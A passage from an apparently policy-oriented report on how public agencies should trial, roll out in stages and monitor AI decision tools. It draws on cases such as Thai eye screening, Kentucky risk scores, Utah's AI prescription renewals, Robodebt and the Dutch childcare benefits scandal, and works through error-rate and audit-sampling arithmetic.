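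Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used a system for assessing photographs of patients' eyes. The fieldwork took place in two provinces, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The system rejected poor images to protect its accuracy. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses wasted time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated at having to refer people whose eyes looked healthy to them. The system also had to upload every image,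 and at one clinic with a slow connection the staff screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

Rejected images can cause a service to miss cases even when its model is accurate on the images it accepts. Suppose the model finds 95% of cases in the images it accepts but rejects a fifth of all images, and half of the patients whose images are rejected never make the second trip to see a specialist. If the disease is equally common among patients with accepted and rejected images, and the specialists miss nothing, the service finds 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% of cases. An accuracy test that left out the rejected images would still give a figure of 95%.

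The study by Beede and colleagues had no comparison group, so it can't establish whether patients were worse off than under the old system, with its ten-week wait. Some people clearly benefited. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients by herself, and Beede called her "unstoppable" with the tool. The fieldwork also produced a list of faults that Google could fix, for example by training nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases or by changing the model to handle imperfect images.

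The model performed well in Thailand's national screening program. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening cases, in a study of 7,651 patients in which specialists rechecked every image. But 31.5% of the patients needed a referral because of disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight. If Thailand met its target of screening 60% of people with diabetes each year, 850,000 people would need a further appointment at that referral rate, or about 4,250 for each retinal specialist if they handled them all. Reading images faster would not shorten the wait for those appointments.

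### Risk scores in Kentucky

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether a defendant could go home before trial. Reformers hoped that judges would detain fewer people who posed little danger, but by the start of 2016 more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared, according to The Intercept (2020). Ashley Spalding of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy told the outlet that judges often disregarded the tool. Nobody oversaw how they used the scores, and they faced no penalty for ignoring them.

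Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, conclude that the effects of risk assessment tools "depend crucially on how judges use them". A validation study can show that defendants with high scores are more often rearrested, but not whether a state's judges will release more people.

Overrides can also create a bias that is absent from the score. A 2019 study cited by The Intercept found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and demand cash bail when the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson said judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black ones. An audit that compared only the scores of Black and white defendants would have missed this bias.

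Even a judge who cites the score may not be using it as intended. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, reports that they invoked scores selectively to justify harsher decisions while under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. Court records would show the tool as used in each of these decisions. *Judging Risk* also finds that judges vary widely in how they use risk assessments, and that criminal justice lacks detailed rules for using them. One court's results are therefore a poor guide to another's, even if both buy the same software.

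Judges should still be able to override the score, because the law leaves the decision to them and they may learn something important at the hearing that the score omits. But if judges use the tool however they like and nobody records their reasons, the state can't tell good overrides from bad ones.

### What to log

Software makes it easy to record much of what researchers in schools and clinics had to observe in person. The agency should decide what to record before the trial, because it can't reconstruct missing details later.

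| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of eligible cases in which staff saw the output, by office and month | Low, uneven or falling use | Opening the tool is not the same as reading it |
| Time between seeing the output and deciding | Staff approving advice without checking it | The screen may stay open during a phone call |
| Overrides, with reasons and the final decision | Whether staff reject advice, and for which people | The record does not show who was right |
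| Edits to drafts | Whether staff correct the tool | An unchanged draft may be good, or nobody may have read it |
| Cases the system could not process | Bad scans, failed connections, missing data | Staff may give up before the system records a failure |
| Version of the model, its instructions and its thresholds | Why results changed on a particular date | An update can coincide with a new policy |

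Override rates are especially easy to misread. The invented agency's tool gives wrong advice on 12,000 of its 120,000 claims a year. If caseworkers overrode exactly those 12,000, they would make no errors. If they overrode 12,000 claims at random, they would correct 1,200 mistakes, reject good advice 10,800 times and let the other 10,800 mistakes through. They would make 21,600 wrong decisions with the same 10% override rate. The agency needs experts to review a random sample of overridden and accepted advice, without knowing which advice was overridden, and should report the results separately for different groups of claimants.

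Logs are still better than asking staff how much they use a tool. In one drug prevention study in Durlak and DuPre's review, observers' ratings of delivery were related to all three outcomes, while providers' reports of their own delivery were related to none. But logs can't show why staff behave as they do. A log of the Thai system would have shown many rejected images, but someone had to be in the clinic to notice the bad light. The agency should also avoid ranking caseworkers by how often they open the tool, because they would soon learn to open it without reading it.

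### Should staff be free to adapt the system?

Advocates of strict fidelity argue that the evidence supports only the program that researchers tested. If staff change it, they may drop the part that worked, and the agency no longer knows what it is running. Carroll and colleagues note that some researchers think others have exaggerated the case for local adaptation, at least where the evidence for a program does not support adaptation.

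Advocates of adaptation reply that staff know their clients and that changes will happen anyway. In Durlak and DuPre's review, all three studies that measured adaptation found that it was associated with better results. Three studies are not many, and the results may be better because staff who make good changes are also good at their jobs. Still, it would be a mistake to record every departure from the manual as a failure.

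Both papers reach a similar compromise, in which staff keep to the essential components and may change the rest. But researchers seldom know which components are essential. Carroll and colleagues say staff should follow the whole program until researchers know. Durlak and DuPre suggest settling disagreements with an experiment that compares the original version and the staff's version in the same setting.

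Staff should count as using an advisory score as intended if they look at it, weigh it against what else is in the file and record a decision, whether or not they follow the score. In Grimon and Mills's child protection trial, injuries fell although workers did not simply follow the score. An agency that had trained workers to investigate every family above a certain score might have lost this benefit.

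The invented agency could set a few rules, such as requiring a caseworker to read the documents and write down the reason before refusing a claim, but let staff choose when to open the tool. If they began using it only for hard claims, usage would fall. That might be an improvement, because the Los Angeles experiment found that wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions. The agency could test this by letting a random half of caseworkers choose and asking the other half to open the tool for every claim.

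### Is the institution ready?

Many of the obstacles in Thailand existed before the system arrived. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) proposes checking for such problems in advance by assessing both the model and the institution that will use it. Legara, Jose and Martinez, who all work at the AI research center of the Philippine education department, base the proposal on two projects in a large national school system.

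One project estimates young children's body measurements from photographs, to identify those who may need help. The team collected data and built an early model within two months, but extending data collection to other schools took more than six further months because each site required approvals and coordination. The other project looks for signs of learning difficulties in recordings of children reading aloud. The team switched to this idea after finding that the data for its original one did not exist. Before a wider launch, reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, safeguards against stigmatizing labels, and a formal route for referring children to qualified staff. Both projects remain in validation or limited pilots.

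The proposed assessment covers five areas:

- **Operations:** whether the approvals, training, workflow and timing are in place.
- **Data:** whether the institution can obtain and share data that represent the people concerned.
- **Human oversight:** whether qualified people have the time and authority to act on the output or overrule it.
- **Money:** whether there is a budget for maintenance and retraining after the pilot.
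- **Law:** whether the institution has settled consent, privacy and the right to challenge a result.

The answers determine whether a system should stop, stay in internal validation, run as a limited pilot or go further. For example, unresolved doubts about whether the data can legally be shared might stop a project, while a shortage of trained operators might only limit it to a pilot. Legara and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for these decisions.

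The proposal usefully turns "a human will review the output" into a question about staffing. But Legara and colleagues derived the five areas from the same two projects they use to illustrate them, so the projects can't show that the assessment predicts success. They say independent teams need to test the assessment in other sectors and countries before anyone recommends it for general use. To avoid a long delay, an agency should concentrate on the conditions that would change its decision.

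The invented agency could start with the 21,600 claims its tool would flag each year. If checking a flag properly takes 20 minutes, checking them all would take 7,200 hours a year, or about four full-time caseworkers. If the agency can spare only two, it has enough staff to use the tool on about half its claims, however accurate the model is.

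## Expanding in stages and monitoring after deployment

After a good field trial, an agency with enough staff to check the tool's flags could give the tool to every office at once, but the trial's result might not hold across all of them. Few agencies have expanded their use of AI far enough to find out. In a 2025 survey of US federal agencies that Ho and colleagues cite, 41% were running small AI pilots and 16% were expanding their use of AI, but only 8% were seeing results from mature programs.

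### Why effects shrink

Trials of nudges show how far results can fall between academic studies and government use. A nudge is a small change in how an agency presents a choice, such as a reminder or a plainer letter. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials in academic journals with 126 government trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest government nudge teams in the United States. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the encouraged step by 8.7 percentage points (a relative increase of 33.4%) in the journal trials and by 1.4 points (8.0%) in the government trials.

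Selective publication, made worse by small trials, explains about 70% of the gap between the journals' results and those of the government teams. Removing that share would cut the journals' figure from 8.7 points to about 3.6. Most of the remaining difference arose because the government teams tried different kinds of nudges, so poor delivery by government was not the main reason for the gap. An agency that reads about a striking result should therefore expect a smaller one, even if its staff do everything right.

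In Kenya, the government's delivery does seem to have been the problem. Earlier trials run by nonprofits had found that students learned more when schools hired an extra teacher on a short contract. Researchers then tested this in 192 government primary schools across the country, according to J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*. A lottery decided which schools got a teacher and whether a nonprofit or the government ran the program. Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations where the nonprofit ran it and did not rise where the government did.

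*Scaling Up What Works* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues) attributes the difference to implementation problems and to the political reaction that the expansion provoked. The government was slower to pay its teachers. The teachers' union fought the short contracts and pressed for permanent jobs, which weakened the incentive the contracts were meant to create. A small pilot could not have revealed the union's reaction, because a few dozen temporary teachers did not threaten anyone.

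AI pilots often resemble the nonprofit's version of the program. The vendor's engineers answer support calls, the offices have volunteered, and nobody has yet proposed cutting jobs. Before a full rollout, the agency should run one stage with its own trainers and help desk, and only the vendor support that the contract promises. If the benefit disappears at that stage, the agency will find out while most offices still use the old process.

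### Stages and gates

The invented agency, which decides 10,000 claims a month, could expand like this.

| Stage | Claims decided with the tool | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, chosen by lot | Caseworkers use the tool as instructed, experts find no serious fault that keeps recurring, and the agency has practiced switching the tool off |
| 2 | 50%, chosen by lot | In a blind review of about 3,200 claims from each half, the half with the tool has fewer wrong decisions and no more wrongful refusals |
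| 3 | 90%, with ordinary support | The benefit persists for a year, including in offices that did not volunteer |
| Renewal | 90% | Permission ends after two years unless the agency shows that the tool still beats the service without it |

Before each stage begins, the agency should write down the evidence required at its gate, and someone outside the project should judge that evidence. If the evidence is missing or unclear, the tool stays at its present stage. This default matters because project teams tend to treat a missed target as a reason for more time at the next stage.

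The 10% of claims left out at stage 3 form a holdout group, chosen at random and handled without the tool so that the agency can keep measuring the tool's effect. If the tool cuts wrong decisions from 10% to 8%, leaving out 1,000 claims a month results in 20 more wrong decisions each month. But if an update made the tool increase the error rate by three percentage points instead of reducing it, the tool would cause 270 more wrong decisions each month on the other 9,000 claims. The holdout is worth having if it helps the agency notice such a fault even a few weeks sooner. When a tool prevents catastrophic harm, an agency should shrink the holdout or replace it with a comparison against offices that have not yet adopted the tool.

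Experts should re-decide a random sample of claims decided with the tool and claims decided without it, without knowing which are which. The agency should draw a fixed number from each group. At stage 1, a sample of 400 from all claims would include only about 40 decided with the tool, so the margin of error on their error rate would be more than eight percentage points.

Staff and claimants can report faults that a random sample can miss, because a fault that affects 1 claim in 5,000 may never enter the sample. Ho and colleagues describe a New York City chatbot that wrongly told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Anyone who knew the law could have spotted this error from one answer. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how common errors are, since it may fall only because people have given up reporting them.

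Appeals have a similar weakness, as Michigan's fraud system showed. The agency can learn more from the reasons appeals succeed than from how many do. If five appeals succeed because the same kind of payslip was misread, that justifies checking every other claim with that kind of payslip. To reach people who do not appeal, the agency can re-decide a random sample of refusals and pay those who were eligible.

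Officials can use quick measures to monitor a system between reviews. IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026) suggests that ministries track, for example, consultation time, completed tasks and how often staff override the system. A sudden change in the override rate is a good reason to look at claims. *Governing AI* also warns that an independent evaluator who repeats the vendor's figures is worse than none, because officials then trust the result more than they should.

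### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is using gates on a live medical service. Doctronic, a health technology company, has an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for $4, and the state has agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against it for 12 months. The system covers 192 drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants but no controlled substances. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases.

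| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic must send monthly reports, and Utah can end the agreement at any time. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, calls the safeguards meaningful, which is fair for phase 1. The pilot was still in that phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so at least the company did not rush through it.

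The gates are weaker than they look, however, because the plan fixes how many patients each phase needs but sets no passing score for any of its measures, such as how often doctors agree with the system. If doctors had agreed with only 70% of the renewals, the state and the company would have had to negotiate whether phase 2 could begin.

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the figure to 97%. This method can only raise the figure, because no second physician reviewed the 91% that the first had approved, so 91% is the better estimate. The state has started an independent review.

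The patient numbers are also too small to rule out rare harm. By the rule of thumb for test sets, finding no serious errors in 250 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.2%. Finding none in another 1,000 would lower that limit to about 0.24%. But Fierce Healthcare describes phase 2 as a check of only 10% of cases. If that is now the plan, 1,000 patients would yield about 100 reviews, which alone could not rule out an error rate of 3%.

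After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported that nobody had notified the office of a serious safety incident, but that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet because most outcomes will be measured in later phases. Even then, it will be hard to tell whether AI renewals lead more people to take their medicine, because the plan has no comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way. Use has been modest, with the AI completing fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September, according to company data cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

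The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill, which addresses the concern about phase 1 but not about later phases. The two sides have since formed a working group. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state has meanwhile approved three more health pilots that could eventually run without human review.

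A draft state law from November 2026 is stricter about what counts as review. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), neither checking a sample nor checking a decision after it has reached the patient would count as meaningful review. By that standard, phases 2 and 3 of the Doctronic plan have no meaningful review. The draft would still allow such systems, but only under temporary agreements like Doctronic's.

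### Conditional approval in Britain

In 2022 NICE, which advises Britain's health service, began using early value assessment for tools that look useful but lack the evidence for a full verdict. NICE can allow hospitals to use such a tool while the company and the health service collect specified evidence. It can also restrict the tool to research or advise against it.

In 2023 NICE said hospitals should use AI for chest X-rays of people with suspected lung cancer only in research, because there was too little evidence on how it would perform for those patients. In January 2025 it allowed the use of four AI tools that look for broken bones, provided a health professional still reads every image. A missed fracture can be painful and costly, but it usually comes to light sooner than a missed tumor, so it is less dangerous to use the tool while waiting for more evidence.

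Conditional approval is better than a permanent grade because NICE names the missing evidence and plans a later review. But hospitals may come to depend on the tool before that review. They may have reorganized their shifts around it and have no comparison group left. An agency that adopts this approach should collect results from offices without the tool before it grants conditional approval, and should budget for returning to work without it.

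### What 400 re-checks a month can show

Suppose the invented agency has reached stage 3, and the tool has cut wrong decisions from 10% to 8%. Experts re-decide 400 claims a month to make sure the gain lasts. For a random sample of n decisions with an error rate of r, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

With r = 0.08 and n = 400, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0736 / 400) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. A service with a true error rate of 8% will usually produce monthly results between 5.3% and 10.7%. If the true rate went back up to 10%, which would erase the whole benefit, a typical month's result would still fall inside that range.

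If the agency investigates only when a month's result is above the range, it has about a one in three chance of noticing the return to 10% in any given month. Pooling six months gives 2,400 claims and a margin of 1.1 points, which raises the chance to about 93% if the rate was 10% for all six months. If the rate rose only halfway through, the pooled average would be 9% and the chance would be less than 50%.

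The agency could also use the monthly alarm for six months without pooling. This would be about as likely to catch the problem, and would sometimes catch it much sooner, but the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 15%, compared with 2.5% for the pooled check. A sensible compromise is to check another 1,000 claims immediately after a high month, and to stop the tool only if that check confirms the result.

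More experts would shorten the wait. The table assumes that two experts spend 15 minutes each on every claim.

| Claims re-checked per month | Months until the margin is 1.1 points | Expert hours per month |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6 | 200 |
| 800 | 3 | 400 |
| 1,200 | 2 | 600 |
| 2,400 | 1 | 1,200 |

The speed of expansion should depend on these numbers. With 400 re-checks a month, four weeks is too short for the agency to know whether the last stage went well. It can either wait about six months between stages or pay for more experts. Confirming at stage 2 that the tool beats the comparison group takes longer, because the agency must re-check 3,200 claims from each half, which takes eight months at 400 a month per half.

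The larger the stage, the more wrong decisions a fault causes before anyone notices it. If the tool stopped helping, the error rate on its claims rose from 8% to 10%, and nobody noticed for six months, the fault would cause 120 wrong decisions if the tool was used on a tenth of claims and 1,080 if it was used on 90%. Ho and colleagues mention a state whose AI supplier or agency boasted of clearing a massive backlog of benefit claims within a month. At that pace, an agency that re-checks 400 claims a month would have decided the whole backlog before it had a useful estimate of the error rate.

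### When the cases change

An alarm shows that decisions have got worse, but the tool may not be the cause. Suppose 20% of claims are hard. With the tool, caseworkers get 20% of the hard claims and 5% of the easy ones wrong, so the overall error rate is 8%. A recession then doubles the share of hard claims to 40%. The overall error rate rises to 11%, although the tool and the caseworkers are as good as before.

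A holdout group of caseworkers who work without the tool helps the agency avoid a mistaken conclusion. If they get 26% of hard claims and 6% of easy ones wrong, their overall error rate rises from 10% to 14% as hard claims become more common. The error rate with the tool rises from 8% to 11%, so the tool's benefit has grown from two percentage points to three, and withdrawing it in response to the alarm would increase errors. Without a holdout group, the agency would see only the rise in errors with the tool.

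Change can also make the tool itself less accurate, for example when employers adopt a new payslip that the model misreads. The error rate would then rise in cases handled with the tool and stay the same in the holdout. Breaking the audit down by type of document or claimant helps locate the fault, though a few hundred re-checks will often include too few cases from small groups to detect it.

### When the vendor changes the model

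Vendors have good reasons to update their models, but an update can make the agency's earlier test results unreliable. Doctronic's physicians judged that the system was too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That might well benefit patients, but the physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals from a more cautious version, and the additional renewals would be ones that version declined. The company should again have physicians check those renewals in advance.

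Manufacturers can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain future changes to a medical device along with the device itself, under a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, published in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and inform users, and specifies the results the new version must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks. The manufacturer can release an update without a new application if it stays within the plan and passes its tests. Any significant change outside the plan needs new approval.

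For example, a manufacturer might get permission in advance to retrain an image reader on pictures from a new brand of camera, as long as its sensitivity on a separate set of patients does not fall below 90%. It could not use the same plan to start diagnosing a different disease. This approach is weak because the manufacturer tests the updates itself, and mostly for accuracy. An update could pass these tests but present its warnings differently, leading doctors to ignore them.

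The FDA's rules do not cover benefits software, but an agency can put a similar plan in its contract. The hypothetical agency might use this plan.

| Change | Test before the change goes live |
|---|---|
| Layout of the screen | Run a fixed set of past claims to confirm that the output is the same, then watch how staff use the new screen |
| Instructions to the model, or the threshold for a flag | Validate on recent past claims, report results for each group of claimants, and recalculate how many flags staff will have to check |
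| A new model | Do the same, repeat claims to test consistency, run the model silently for a month, then start again on a tenth of claims |
| New eligibility rules | Test on claims that experts have decided under the new rules, because old decisions follow the old ones |
| A new language, program or type of claimant | Validate and run silently on those cases alone |
| Less human checking, or letting the tool decide | Run a new field trial |

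Urgent security fixes may have to go live before they are tested. The agency should then run the tests within days and keep the old version ready. If a version is faulty, the log of versions lets the agency find and reopen the affected decisions, as Mukundan and colleagues would require. The Utah draft would similarly require hospitals to record which version of each AI tool they run. This matters more now because, from December 28, 2026, a federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how their predictive tools were built or how well they perform, according to Nonalgorithmic.

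### When staff lose their skills

People who rely on a tool may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that began using AI in colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

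This was an observational study, so the fall may have other causes. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients or the workload may have changed. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations that did use AI, which is also below the 28.4% from before the launch. Trials generally find that AI helps doctors detect more adenomas, so something else may have lowered the rate both with and without AI. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. Still, a possible loss of a fifth of detections is large enough for a clinic to check its own figures.

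Skill loss can also make a tool look better than it is. Suppose the invented agency's caseworkers consistently get 8% of decisions wrong with the tool, while their error rate on holdout claims rises over the years from 10% to 12% because they are out of practice. The measured benefit doubles from two percentage points to four, although claimants are no better off. To detect this, the agency should compare the holdout's error rate with the rate before launch, allowing for any change in the mix of claims. Repeating the test every year on practice claims of the same difficulty would also reveal a decline.

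All caseworkers get regular practice if each handles some holdout claims, but it is unknown whether one claim in ten is enough to preserve their skills. A small group that always works without the tool would be a safer reserve if the system failed, and it would provide a cleaner comparison. The agency would have to choose the group's members at random so that they did not differ from other staff.

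### Robodebt

Monitoring does no good if the people who receive the results ignore them. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and demanded that benefit recipients repay money they often did not owe. It spread people's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, the same mistake Michigan's system made with quarterly wages. People had to find old payslips to prove that the averages were wrong.

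Robodebt was simple automation and involved no AI. Staff had previously used the averages only as a clue and investigated about 20,000 cases a year. Once the agency removed most of the investigation work, it could send up to 20,000 letters a week.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the launch, that debts based on averaging would not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to ministers left out this advice. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt, and he made several similar rulings that year. The agency complied in those cases but kept sending letters to everyone else. It did not appeal, so no higher court examined the question, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level.

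The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that such a debt was unlawful. By then the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. An audit would have been useful, but the agency's own lawyers and the tribunal had already told it that the method was wrong.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay all the childcare benefits they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, part of its system was an AI model that learned from past cases to give applications a risk score, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of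 nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

The worst consequences, however, came from people and rules. Under a strict reading of the law, a parent who had not paid a small part of the childcare costs, or could not document the payment, had to repay the whole year's benefit. Officials also stopped payments to entire groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency. A perfectly fair risk model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but the parents it selected would have faced the same demands.

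Here too, the tax authority received clear warnings. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser there, wrote that it had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice. That August the national ombudsman published a critical report on the same cases and also called for compensation. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, a month after a parliamentary committee called what happened an unprecedented injustice.

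Appeal results would have been misleading in this case. Until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments, so many parents lost. An agency that watched only its success rate in court would have concluded that its decisions were sound. The repayment amounts were a better signal, since a demand for a year's benefits over a small missing payment should worry anyone who reads the file.

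An agency can make warnings harder to ignore by deciding in advance which ones require it to pause the tool. The invented agency could pause it if a lawyer advises in writing that its decisions lack a legal basis, if claimants win two appeals on the same ground, or if a follow-up audit confirms a high error rate. Someone outside the program would then have 30 days to investigate and publish reasons for resuming. Some pauses would be needless, and a month without a good tool would lead to about 200 more wrong decisions. But a bad tool would add about 9,600 if it kept running for 32 months, as Robodebt did after Carney's first ruling.
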